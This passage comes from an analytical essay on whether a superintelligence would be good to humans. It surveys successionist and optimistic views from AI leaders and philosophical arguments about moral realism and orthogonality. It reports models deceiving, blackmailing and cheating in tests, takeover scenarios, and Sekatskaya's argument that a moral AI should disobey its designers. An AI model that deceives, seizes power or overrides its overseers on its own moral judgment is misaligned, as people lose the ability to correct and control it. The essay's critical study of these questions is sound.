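Alexander's other objection was that nobody knows how to make a machine maximally curious. Developers can reward it for behaviour that looks curious, such as finding lost Mayan cities, but many different goals would produce that behaviour. One such goal is to be certain of the position of every atom in the solar system. A machine with this goal would explore while it was weak. Once it was strong enough, it might destroy the solar system, because it could be certain about an empty one. Yudkowsky had raised the same difficulty about Hibbard's smiling faces.

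Alexander thought developers should first learn to build machines that follow orders, since their owners could tell them to stop. But he shared Musk's dislike of fixing one group's values in a machine forever. He imagined a superintelligent moral reasoner that could find contradictions in our ethics, as people once noticed that slavery contradicted their other principles, but he thought it would need some good principles to start from.

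Musk has never claimed certainty. He told Patel that "these things are only probabilities" and that humans would not control something vastly more intelligent than they are. Hetzner (2025) reports in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that in July 2025 Musk thought AI would "most likely" be good for humanity and wanted to be there to see it even if it wasn't. A month earlier, Musk had said that he dragged his feet on AI until he realised that it was coming anyway and that he would rather take part than watch. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes this as an example of how people talk themselves into joining a race.

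In 2023 Musk distrusted attempts to give a machine a morality, because somebody would have to choose it. By April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, his advice had changed. He reportedly told the jury that AI "could kill us all" (Fortune, 2026). According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he compared it to a very smart child, whom you can't control once it grows up but in whom you can instil honesty, integrity and goodness.

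### Page, Sutton and Verdon on AI as our successor

Musk told the same jury that OpenAI exists because of an argument he had with Google cofounder Larry Page. He said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine as long as AI survived. When Musk called that insane, Page called him a "speciesist", according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) explains the word to mean that Musk cares more about humans than about an AI that might be sentient.

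Page's views are hard to establish because we have them secondhand, and Musk was telling the story to support his own case. The physicist Max Tegmark gave a milder account of the quarrel in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, which Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes. In Tegmark's account, Page called digital life the desirable next step in cosmic evolution and said that if we let digital minds be free, the outcome is "almost certain to be good". That prediction comes close to the claim that superintelligence will be benevolent. The remark Musk remembers is a judgment that human extinction would be acceptable, which someone could make without expecting the machines to be kind. Moravec's talk of mind children presented readers with the same two claims.

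The charge of speciesism has some merit. If a machine could suffer, it would be hard to justify ignoring its pain merely because it was made of silicon. But a person can object to the death of eight billion people without ranking species, just as someone who thinks cats and dogs matter equally can object to killing all the dogs to make room for cats.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, said in 2023 that AI could displace us from existence and that "we should not resist succession", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). He has since founded his own AI lab, where he plans to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, according to Constantin's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (July 2026).

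In September 2025, Sutton gave Patel a four-step argument that succession, either to AI or to humans enhanced by it, is inevitable. He said that no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, so nobody can impose a single plan; that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; that they will not stop at the human level; and that over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

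Patel accepted all four steps, but the last is questionable, since many intelligent people work for less intelligent ones. The gap between humans and a superintelligence would be much larger than any gap between people, which supports Sutton's argument, but the machine's goals would also matter. Even if the last step holds, the argument is about power rather than benevolence, and Sutton said plainly that succession could turn out well or badly.

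He gives separate reasons for welcoming it. He divides the history of the universe into four stages, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. He argues that we will understand the minds we design and be able to change them, whereas evolution copies creatures that nobody understands. He thinks we can choose to regard these minds as our offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified. In a *Wall Street Journal* essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compared AIs to children, whom parents would not want to fit with an off switch, and saw nothing sacred about human DNA.

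Patel replied that calling the machines family is little reason to hand them the future, because the Nazis were human too, and nobody would want to hand the future to Nazis just because they were our descendants. Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over who controls states or atom bombs, and that humanity's record is poor enough to make him open to change. When Patel suggested giving AIs good values, as parents do with children, Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone could agree on.

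He added that change should be voluntary. That would be a strong safeguard if anyone could enforce it, but his first step says that no organisation can arrange the world's future and his fourth gives power to the machines, which leaves nobody able to insist on consent. At a conference in July 2026 he suggested that humans might one day rebuild their minds digitally after death, much as an AI can restart once someone reconnects the power, according to China Daily's *图灵奖获得者萨顿：AI如何理解死亡* (2026). If so, succession might end fewer lives permanently, provided the successors chose to bring people back.

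The physicist Guillaume Verdon bases his case on thermodynamics. In 2022, posting as Beff Jezos, he helped to start effective accelerationism, or e/acc, whose founding texts describe a universe that favours forms of life that capture more energy, and therefore growing intelligence. He concluded that people should speed this process up, and he wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". But a physical tendency does not give anyone a reason to help it along. The Dutch, for example, build dikes because rivers tend to flood low ground. Verdon's standard is also based on energy and intelligence rather than kindness, so a superintelligence could meet it while treating every other creature as a source of energy.

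Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) describes two camps among a number of accelerationists who were asked about the danger from AI. "Naive optimists" said that technology had always been good for people and that AI, as the ultimate technology, would be the best yet. "Honest extinctionists" thought that people had benefited from technology only because they were the only intelligent beings, and that AI would take over this position. The second camp has the better reading of history, because steam engines made weavers redundant but could not take ownership of the mills from people.

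It is unclear how many people want humanity to have a successor. The *Wall Street Journal* essay calls the position niche but says it has influential believers, and the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian MPs that some people in the industry want AI to replace us, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. In 2025 the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella held a symposium called "Worthy Successor" in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. He thinks AI developers should try to create an intelligence so powerful and wise that we would gladly let it decide the future of life, according to a *Wired* report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. By saying "worthy", Faggella concedes that a successor could be unworthy, so anyone who shares his ideal has a reason to oppose building superintelligence until somebody can tell a worthy successor from an unworthy one.

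### Hendrycks's attack on successionism

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advised xAI at its launch, attacked such hopes in a September 2026 article in AI Frontiers. He aimed it mainly at utilitarians inside AI companies, and to a lesser extent at accelerationists. He argued that people who imagine a universe full of blissful AIs may be willing to risk human extinction to bring it about.

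The article drew replies from effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good. Many of them are sympathetic to utilitarianism. One had recommended the article in a forum post, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, and several commenters disagreed. One argued that a utilitarian who wants happy AIs still has to work out how to give them the right goals, because a machine with arbitrary goals would not produce happiness for anybody. Another said that utilitarians can want humans to stay in charge, since AIs may feel nothing or mostly suffer.

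Some invented numbers show how far the first reply goes. Suppose a utilitarian values a universe of blissful AIs at 1,000,000, a future with humans and no superintelligence at 1, and a dead universe at 0. If she rushes, she has a 10 percent chance of the blissful universe and otherwise gets the dead one. If she spends ten years on safety first, the chance rises to 50 percent:

Rush: 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000

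Take ten years: 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000

She will want caution as much as Hendrycks does. But if the only alternative to building the machine is a permanent ban, which is worth 1, she will accept a 99 percent chance that everyone dies for nothing, because a 1 percent chance of success is worth 10,000. Hendrycks's worry is reasonable about someone who holds these values with confidence. Her decision depends on the figure of 1,000,000, which the commenter who doubted that AIs would be happy was in effect questioning.

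Another commenter complained that Hendrycks rejected impartiality because he disliked the conclusion it led to. Slave owners would also have disliked the conclusions of an impartial ethics. The point about method is fair, but slave owners could free their slaves without dying, whereas Hendrycks is objecting to a theory that might require everyone's death. The same discussion centred on "eigenism", his alternative, which the commenters took to give more weight to those more closely connected to us. Hendrycks denies that it supports racism. One commenter replied that, according to a table in the paper on eigenism, a family dog has about three quarters of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined.

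### Machines with no wish to harm us

The investor Marc Andreessen is an ally of the accelerationists and has named Verdon's alter ego among his "patron saints", but he makes a different claim. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he argued that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. He wrote that it has not evolved to fight for survival and will not come alive and want to kill us any more than a toaster will.

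Andreessen's claim that machines have no wants is nearly the reverse of the benevolence claim, because a machine without wants has no benevolence either. Yet the same essay promises every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely compassionate". The two statements are consistent only if the tutor's compassion is a way of behaving rather than a motive. In that case, Andreessen has to allow that a machine could also behave ruthlessly without a motive, as a chess program does when it takes the queen without hating its opponent.

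Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks and led AI research at Meta for years, makes a more careful version of the argument. In a 2019 essay for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. They wrote that humans have that drive because they evolved as social animals that compete for rank, and that machines will lack it unless someone builds it in. LeCun has repeated this argument in debates since 2023.

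The claim that intelligence brings no wish to dominate is half of the orthogonality thesis. If it is true, it is hard to see why intelligence would bring kindness. Bostrom argued that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a machine could seek power without enjoying it. LeCun's answer is that good behaviour comes from design. He wants systems that can act only to complete the tasks people give them, within guardrails built into their structure, and in 2025 he named submission to humans and empathy as two of these guardrails. He expects engineers to improve such designs step by step, as they did with jet engines.

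Sam Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) sounds more like Kurzweil. It says that the takeoff has begun and that the coming decades will bring enormous gains in science and wealth. But "gentle" describes how people will experience the change, and Altman doesn't claim that the machines will be gentle by nature. He wanted people first to solve the alignment problem, so that AI works towards what we really want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. His example of failure was social media feeds, which predict users' short-term preferences well and keep them scrolling. This example counts against the idea that a system that understands us will therefore serve us.

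Altman expressed a different hope in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*, where he wrote that we would be the first species to design our own descendants and that merging with them was probably our best chance. He has been concerned about the danger for just as long. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), reporting on the OpenAI trial, describe the protection of humanity from AI as the cause that first brought Altman and Musk together. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, which suggests that it does not expect such systems to align themselves.

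### Goodness as something people have to build

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is the best-known optimistic essay by the head of an AI company. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that helps to cure most diseases and lift poor countries out of poverty. The essay describes what could happen if people have already dealt with the risks, although its title, from a poem by Richard Brautigan, suggests kindly machines. Amodei ends with the hope that fairness and cooperation tend to win in the long run. He illustrates it with one of Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a rich and free society run largely by benevolent AIs, in which a man from the Culture beats the emperor of a brutal empire at the empire's own game. Musk also told Patel that the Culture novels were probably the closest thing to a good future. The novels are not evidence about engineering,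 because Banks could simply decide that his machines were kind.

Amodei's claim is also about human societies, whose members need one another. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he rejected two opposite views about AI itself. The first is that an AI trained to do what people ask could no more go rogue than a robot vacuum cleaner could. He answered that developers grow these systems more than they build them, and that models have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated in tests. The second is that training will inevitably make a powerful AI seek power, because power helps with nearly every task. He thought people who held this view mistook a vague argument about incentives for a proof and assumed that the AI would have one narrow goal.

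According to Amodei, a model picks up many humanlike motives and characters from the writing it learns from, and later training mostly selects among them. This claim is part of the argument from training. But the writing also contains villains, and Amodei listed several ways that learning from it could go wrong. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it must defeat everyone else. It might also take what it has read about morality to an extreme and decide to exterminate humanity because humans eat animals. Billy Brown had worried about a similar machine in 1999. The danger in this last case comes from a machine that takes ethics seriously but reasons badly, although some would say that the fault is perhaps in the premises we gave it.

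Amodei thinks the odds are good if people act carefully. He has also put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, and *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from If Anyone Builds It, objects that someone who believes this should not compare AI to cars and aeroplanes. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that in September 2026 Amodei called on companies and governments to "pace" the frontier and warned that AI might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He also wanted to include more outside observers. He would have no reason to ask for a slower pace or for observers if he expected intelligence to bring goodness with it.

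Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, wrote in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he had met had a reassuring answer to how to guarantee that a self-improving superintelligence is safe. He proposed instead to build a "subordinate, controllable" AI that always serves people, works mostly in specific fields and has limited freedom to act.

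Suleyman's medical example fits this plan. Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85 percent of a set of difficult published cases, while human doctors managed about 20 percent at best, and a system can do that without any views about how the world should be. His proposal to give everyone an AI companion that knows them closely and will "push back" in their best interests fits less well. To do this well, a companion has to judge what is good for a person even when the person disagrees, and a machine that can do that is no longer a narrow tool. He also admitted that developers who accept fewer limits may move faster than those who follow his advice.

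Ilya Sutskever, who cofounded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, wants to build AI that cares about others. In November 2025 he told Patel that it may be easier to make an AI care about all sentient life than only about humans, because the AI will itself be sentient. He suspected that people feel for animals because the brain models others with the same circuits it uses to model itself, since that is the most efficient way.

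Sutskever adds a mechanism to the argument from empathy. G. Gordon Worley III had objected to Pearce that a superintelligence might model other minds with separate machinery, and Sutskever gives a reason to expect that it would not. But efficiency may favour a different arrangement in today's models. A language model learns to predict millions of human writers before developers train it to speak as an assistant, so it does not start from its own feelings and extend them to us. Sutskever also saw that the plan might not favour humans. If there were a trillion sentient AIs, eight billion people would make up less than 1 percent of those the machine cared about. He thought limiting the power of the strongest systems would help, though he did not know how to do it.

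Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, said at a conference in August 2025 that developers should give AI "maternal instincts" toward people. The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. The mother looks after the baby because evolution gave her the instinct to do so, not because she is clever. Hinton said that engineers would have to find some equivalent, although he did not know how.

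A mother's love doesn't depend on what the baby can do in return, so it could survive any difference in power. But mothers also make decisions for their babies. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, speaking at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton and said that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. In an October 2026 interview described in Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), Hinton also wanted companies to prove that a powerful model is safe before releasing it, as makers of new drugs must, and thought there might be only a year or two left to set this up.

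Suleyman wants a machine that obeys, and Hinton wants one that looks after us. Some people working on AI have apparently given up on obedience. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with an employee of a large AI laboratory who saw no other future after superintelligence than permanent rule by a "hopefully benevolent" AI. He did not prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. During three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo found that many people considered it one of the better possibilities. They hope the AI will be benevolent, whereas Yudkowsky at nineteen was ready to hand over the world because he thought the machine would know what was right.

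| Person | Text | Claim | Recurring argument | Source of goodness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | xAI launch (2023), talk with Patel (2026) | A curious machine will keep humans because they are interesting | Curiosity | A goal that designers choose, followed up by intelligence |
| Page | Remarks reported by Tegmark and Musk | Free digital minds will almost certainly turn out well | Descent | Apparently intelligence |
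| Sutton | Talk with Patel (2025) | Succession is inevitable, and we should think of it positively | Descent | Neither; he allows for bad outcomes |
| Verdon | Writings on e/acc (from 2022) | We should help the universe towards more intelligence | Descent | Neither; he values growth |
| Andreessen | *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) | AI wants nothing, so it will not want to harm us | None | Human control |
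| LeCun | *Scientific American* essay (2019), later statements | Intelligence brings no drive to dominate | None | Design |
| Altman | *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) | Great benefits will follow if we solve alignment | None here; merging in 2017 | Design |
| Amodei | *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) | Disaster is neither impossible nor inevitable | Training, in part | Design |
| Suleyman | *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) | AI should stay limited and subordinate | None | Design and control |
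| Sutskever | Talk with Patel (2025) | An AI that cares for all sentient life may be easier to build | Empathy | Design, with help from how minds model others |
| Hinton | Conference talk (2025) | AI needs something like a mother's instincts | None | Design |

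## Would a superintelligence find moral truth and act on it?

Most of today's laboratory leaders expect that people will have to give a superintelligence good goals. If the argument from moral truth is sound, nobody will have to, because the machine will work out what is right and do it. Yudkowsky's derivation of 1999 took several of the steps for granted. In full, the argument has five premises:

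1. There are moral truths, and they don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants.
2. A superintelligence would discover them.
3. Discovering them would give it a motive to act on them, whatever it wanted before.
4. That motive would outweigh its other goals.
5. The moral truths favour humans.

If all five are true, a superintelligence would treat humans well. The first four would make it good, and the fifth would make it good to humans. An opponent only has to refute one of them, or show that they are unlikely to be true together.

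### Where philosophers stand

Each premise depends on a different philosophical position. The figures below come from *Survey Results* by PhilPapers, an online philosophy index, and cover the 1,785 philosophers who answered its latest survey, in 2020. Each figure counts everyone who accepted or leaned towards a view, and some people chose more than one answer.

| Premise | Position it needs | Held by | Denied by | Survey |
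|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral truths exist | Moral realism | Derek Parfit, Peter Railton | J. L. Mackie, Simon Blackburn | Realism 62%, anti-realism 26% |
| A superintelligence would find them | Good reasoning leads to moral truth | Kant, Parfit | Mackie, Sharon Street | No direct question |
| Finding them would move it | Motivational internalism | R. M. Hare, Michael Smith | Railton, David Brink | Internalism 41%, externalism 39% |
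| The motive would win | Moral knowledge always prevails | Socrates in *Protagoras* | Most present-day internalists | No direct question |
| The truths favour humans | A moral theory that protects us | Many Kantians | Some utilitarians | Deontology 32%, consequentialism 31%, virtue ethics 37% |

The claim that a superintelligence would find moral truth looks strongest if ethics resembles mathematics. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) makes this comparison, saying that a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who all prove the same theorem correctly will agree about it. But mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and nobody has a comparable test for a moral claim. Street argues that evolution shaped our moral feelings because they helped our ancestors reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they matched moral truths that are independent of us. A machine that learned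 its ethics from human writing would start from the same feelings, and it is hard to say what other starting point a machine could use.

Support for realism and support for internalism also tend to come from different people. About 62 percent of philosophers favour realism and 41 percent favour internalism, so if the two views were unrelated, about 25 percent would hold both. The real figure is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely to be externalists. Some philosophers, such as Blackburn, think that judging lying wrong is a way of being against lying. That would explain why the judgment moves people, but it would also mean that they haven't discovered a fact that already existed. If the judgment is instead a belief about a fact, like the belief that Everest is the highest mountain, we need an explanation of why everyone who holds it should want anything in particular.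 Among specialists in the nature of morality, according to Dung, 65 percent favour realism, while 45 percent favour externalism and 41 percent favour internalism.

### Thinking about everything except the goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, suggest that a generally intelligent machine could question its own goals. They consider the familiar story of a chess program that becomes dangerous when it stops looking only at the board and realises that it could win more often with more electricity, or by killing its opponents. To realise this, the program has to widen its view of what is relevant. In their comparison, it would have to think like a general, who keeps deciding which battles matter and may give one up to win the war, rather than like a foot soldier, who looks for a good way to carry out his orders.

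Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. In the usual story, it can work out that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or kill everyone to be sure of winning. Yet apparently it can't work out that winning by skill is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. They ask why a machine that can see what is relevant to winning would never see the relevance of asking whether to win.

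The examples don't show a mind giving up a final goal. Each battle that the general abandons was a means of winning the war, and the adult who lets a child win at chess already cares whether the child enjoys the game.

Häggström answers that a machine can consider an idea without coming to believe it. The Go machine can consider the idea that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, but it can also consider the idea that the Moon is made of green cheese, and the more intelligent it is, the less likely it is to believe that. Whether it comes to believe the idea about promises depends on whether the idea is true, which depends on what "better" means. If "better" means "better for winning at Go", the idea is false whenever the promise makes no difference to the game. If it means "better by a standard that binds everyone", the idea may well be true, but then Müller and Cannon have assumed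 moral realism.

Häggström adds that the machine might accept a moral claim without being motivated by it. It could agree that killing all humans would break the Ten Commandments, or would greatly reduce the world's happiness, and go on with its plan because it cares about neither. Müller and Cannon do discuss a machine that has moral insight without moral motivation, and they ask whether a superintelligence with no motivation would be dangerous at all. A machine that wanted nothing might be harmless, but one that lacked only moral motivation would still have other goals, such as winning at Go.

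### A machine that has to learn what it wants

Steve Petersen's defence avoids this difficulty because it concerns a machine that doesn't yet have a settled goal to give up. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) begins with how hard it is to give a machine any complex goal. "Make as many paperclips as possible" sounds simple, but it leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that snap when used. It also leaves open whether clips count if they can never hold paper because the machine has turned all the paper and people into clips. A machine that had to make useful clips would be far less dangerous. Programmers could never answer all such questions in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

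Petersen argues that a machine could learn a final goal, despite a problem he calls "Hume's dilemma", which seems to rule this out. If the machine changes its goal for a reason, it must be judging the goal by some further standard, and that standard was its real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and it has learned nothing. Petersen replies that the machine can use coherence as its standard, looking for the version of its goal that fits best with everything else it believes and wants. He thinks coherence has enough content to guide a choice without being a goal in its own right. People seem to do something similar. When Scrooge comes to value cheerful company above money, we think he has changed what he fundamentally wants and has also got better at seeing what is worth wanting.

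Coherence alone does not make anyone good. As the philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out, a Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible could be perfectly consistent. Petersen therefore adds an argument about personal identity:

1. To carry out a plan, a machine needs its future self to cooperate.
2. Software can copy and rewrite itself, so there is no sharp line between the machine's future self and a separate successor that carries on its goals.
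3. The same holds in the other direction. The machine is carrying on its designers' goals, so what they intended helps to determine what its own goal is.
4. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and other people's, so the machine has to find the most coherent way of combining everyone's.

Petersen thinks combining everyone's goals in this way is plausibly the same thing as ethical reasoning. He needs the fourth step in case the designer has a malicious goal, such as revenge on a former boss.

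Petersen supports the first step with Street's version of the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Street's character, Hortense, books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. She knows that she will be horrified when the day comes and would otherwise cancel, so she hires thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks she is more like two people at war in the same body than one person with an odd preference.

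His third step is persuasive. A machine that is unsure what counts as a paperclip has good reason to ask what the people who ordered the clips wanted them for. The fourth step is much weaker. Even if there is no sharp line between its designers and strangers, a machine could give its designers' wishes great weight and a stranger's almost none. It could also understand its makers' plans without sharing them, just as a woman whose parents raised her to run the family farm may become a dentist. Petersen could reply that the woman has goals of her own, whereas his machine is still looking for some. But training might give a machine strong goals before it could reason about whose goals to adopt.

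Petersen's argument can work even if there are no moral truths, because the machine only has to make sense of goals that people actually have. He admits that it doesn't cover a machine with a simple goal, such as making as many objects as possible of one exact alloy, shape and size. If such a goal were enough to produce a superintelligence, he writes, we would "still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 percent. His case rests on six claims, and even if each had an 82 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all six being true would be only 0.82⁶, or about 30 percent.

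### Knowing what is right without caring

Dung agrees with defenders of superintelligence that it might write better papers on ethics than any human and might be perfectly able to revise its goals. But if it wants only paperclips, it has no reason of its own to revise that goal, just as Bostrom's machine that calculated pi had no reason to start caring about hospital patients.

Häggström describes a case in which a paperclip machine would change its goal. A more powerful machine captures it and threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the paperclip machine starts caring about ecosystems. If it agrees, the captor promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip machine calculates that accepting will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. The new goal is better, but the machine adopted it only because of a bribe and a threat, and the captor could have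 used the same method to make it value torture.

An obvious objection is that people do revise their final goals after thinking about them. Dung gives two replies. First, our truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up through reasoning. This has some merit, since a hunger striker overrides her appetite without getting rid of it, but it does not explain Scrooge's change of heart very well. Second, machines may differ from us, because developers can set a system's goals separately from its reasoning ability. If so, we can infer little from how humans behave about what a superintelligence must do.

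Motivational internalism, the view that anyone who makes a genuine moral judgment is motivated to act on it, is supposed to show that a superintelligence that knew what was right would also care about it. Dung grants internalism in its strongest form, but replies that it doesn't rule out amoralists, such as a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent ethical advice and feels no inclination to follow it herself. Internalists deny only that she is making genuine moral judgments. They could say the same of a superintelligence that said killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, so internalism doesn't rule out such a machine.

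The argument therefore depends on what it means to discover a moral truth. If discovering one includes being motivated to act on it, a machine could be superb at physics, persuasion and even moral philosophy without ever doing so. Discovery could instead mean being able to answer any moral question correctly. A superintelligence might well manage that, but we couldn't infer from this what it wants. Supporters of the argument can easily shift from the second meaning to the first.

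The argument depends most on the premise that discovering moral truth would give the machine a new motive, because no other premise connects what it knows to what it wants. The next premise, that this motive would outweigh the machine's other motives, adds a further difficulty. Many internalists hold only that moral judgment motivates people who are rational or psychologically normal, and even in those people a stronger desire can override it. A machine with a faint reluctance to kill and an intense desire for paperclips would still kill us to make them.

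A confident moral realist can accept all of this. Brink, for example, believes in objective moral facts and thinks that whether they motivate someone depends on what else that person wants. A man can know that drinking is damaging his liver and not care, though the damage is still real. Similarly, killing people could be objectively wrong, and a machine could know this and not care.

### What the moral truth might ask of us

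Even a machine that always did what was right would not necessarily be good to humans. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) considers what such a machine might do under several leading moral theories. Like Bostrom, he thinks a utilitarian machine might replace us with happier minds. A Kantian machine would be obliged not to lie to us or kill us, but Hendrycks thinks it would not necessarily care whether we flourished, and our lives might go badly in a world that AIs increasingly designed for themselves. This is a little unfair to Kant, who also thought we have a duty to help others, though he left people considerable freedom to decide how much to help.

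Hendrycks argues that even AIs that followed John Rawls's theory might leave humans out. Rawls asked people to imagine choosing the rules of a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position in it they would have. He thought they would make sure that even the worst-off lived well. But Hendrycks says people who try this exercise rarely consider that they might turn out to be a cow, and AIs might similarly fail to consider that they could turn out to be human.

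The economist John Harsanyi also disagreed with Rawls about what people behind the veil would choose. Imagine a society where nine people have a wellbeing of 10 and one has a wellbeing of 1, and another where all ten have 8. Rawls would choose the second, because its worst-off member does much better. Harsanyi would choose the first, because its average is higher, at 9.1. If Harsanyi is right, people behind the veil would choose a form of utilitarianism, and a machine that acted on it might replace us.

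No moral theory has majority support in the PhilPapers survey, so philosophers can't offer much reassurance about what a superintelligence would conclude. Müller and Cannon, who argue against the standard case for AI as an existential risk, write that the claim that human extinction would be ethically best "has some arguments speaking in its favour". They don't endorse the claim, but if two philosophers on the more optimistic side take it seriously, a superintelligence might too.

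Sekatskaya draws the less drastic conclusion that if moral realism is true and an AI discovers that its designers' values contradict the moral truth, it will be obliged to disobey them. Suppose a drug company tells its AI to run painful experiments on mice, and the AI has correctly concluded that a mouse's pain matters as much as a person's. The AI ought to refuse, even if patients then wait years longer for a treatment. Sekatskaya expects that an AI that was a genuine moral agent would also reject any values that treated it as a mere tool. A company that hopes its AI will find the moral truth therefore can't also count on it to obey.

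The company might be unable to tell whether the AI had understood morality better than its designers or had made a mistake. A machine that wanted to escape control for selfish reasons could also claim to have made a moral discovery. If people couldn't understand the AI's reasoning, they would have to trust it or stop it without knowing which was right.

Sekatskaya also does not think that moral truth would force a machine to behave well. Anyone can break a moral law, unlike a physical one, and we can blame people for wrongdoing only because they are able to do wrong. If an AI is free in this sense, it can recognise an obligation and ignore it. She concludes that moral realism would give us "a decent chance", but not a certainty, of sharing values with AI.

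### How much a doubter should concede

Häggström is sceptical about moral realism, and even more so about what he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order", the claim that objective moral truths exist and that any sufficiently intelligent agent would both learn and obey them. But he admits that he can't rule it out, partly because of a weakness in his own case. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked him why a brilliant paperclip-making machine couldn't give up its narrow aim for a worthier one, such as preserving ecosystems. Häggström answered that the real goal of a machine that did this must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier to do. He later saw that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a fixed final goal of making paperclips, which the Tall Order implies it can't.

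At Stuart Armstrong's suggestion, Häggström pictures a machine's goals as a point that moves as the machine thinks and may eventually stop. The point could stop almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but only at the true morality if the Tall Order is right. Between these extremes, there might be a handful of stopping points, some benevolent and some terrible, even if there were no moral truths. Designers would then have to start the machine with goals close enough to a benevolent stopping point to end up there.

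A doubter can therefore give the argument some weight without relying on it. Suppose someone gives the existence of moral truths a 60 percent chance. Taking the earlier premises as given each time, she gives discovery 80 percent, a new motive 30 percent, the victory of that motive 50 percent and a result that favours humans 70 percent. The chance that the whole argument holds is then:

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ 0.05

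These figures are invented, but they show how much each premise matters. If she became certain that moral truths exist and changed nothing else, the result would rise from 5 percent to about 8 percent. If she instead became certain that discovering them creates a motive, it would rise to about 17 percent. Someone who thought there was only a 20 percent chance that moral truths exist, but shared her other estimates, would still get nearly 2 percent.

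Häggström put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at roughly 10 percent. If someone accepted that figure assuming that the argument from moral truth fails, a 5 percent chance that the argument succeeds would lower the risk to 9.5 percent.

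## Are more intelligent people better people?

Someone who doubts that a superintelligence would discover moral truth may still expect it to be good, because intelligent people seem to behave better than others. Hall argued this way in 2007 when he noted that career criminals tend to have low IQs. Alan D. Thompson makes the same case at length in *Solace* (2025). Thompson once chaired Mensa's international committee for gifted families and now advises companies and governments on AI. He writes that "the smarter someone is, the kinder they tend to be", and offers this as a reason not to fear superintelligence.

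### Gifted children

Most of Thompson's evidence about people concerns exceptionally gifted children. The psychologist Lewis Terman, who began following more than 1,500 of them in the 1920s, reported that his nine-year-olds did about as well on tests of trustworthiness and "moral stability" as ordinary fourteen-year-olds. Leta Hollingworth, who studied children with even higher IQs, found them unusually truthful and compassionate. In Australia, Miraca Gross gave some of her subjects the Defining Issues Test, in which people read about moral dilemmas and pick out the considerations they think matter most. Two of these children, with IQs of 163 and 170, appear in Thompson's table with scores of 48 and 50, compared with averages of 44.1 for university students and 28.7 for high school students.

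Two children can't establish a trend, and the test measures how they reason about a dilemma, which may differ from how they treat their classmates. Terman also found many of his subjects by asking teachers to name their brightest pupils, and a teacher may overlook a clever child who bullies others. According to *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), a review of research since 1941, an early writer who publicised Terman's results did not name the moral tests.

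Later researchers got mixed results. Gifted adolescents often do better on the Defining Issues Test, but high academic ability does not reliably predict a high score. In a 2016 experiment, Beißert and Hasselhorn showed 129 German children, aged six to eight, picture stories about stealing, refusing to share and similar wrongs. They judged the strength of each child's moral motivation from the feelings and reasons the child gave, and found no relation between it and the child's intelligence.

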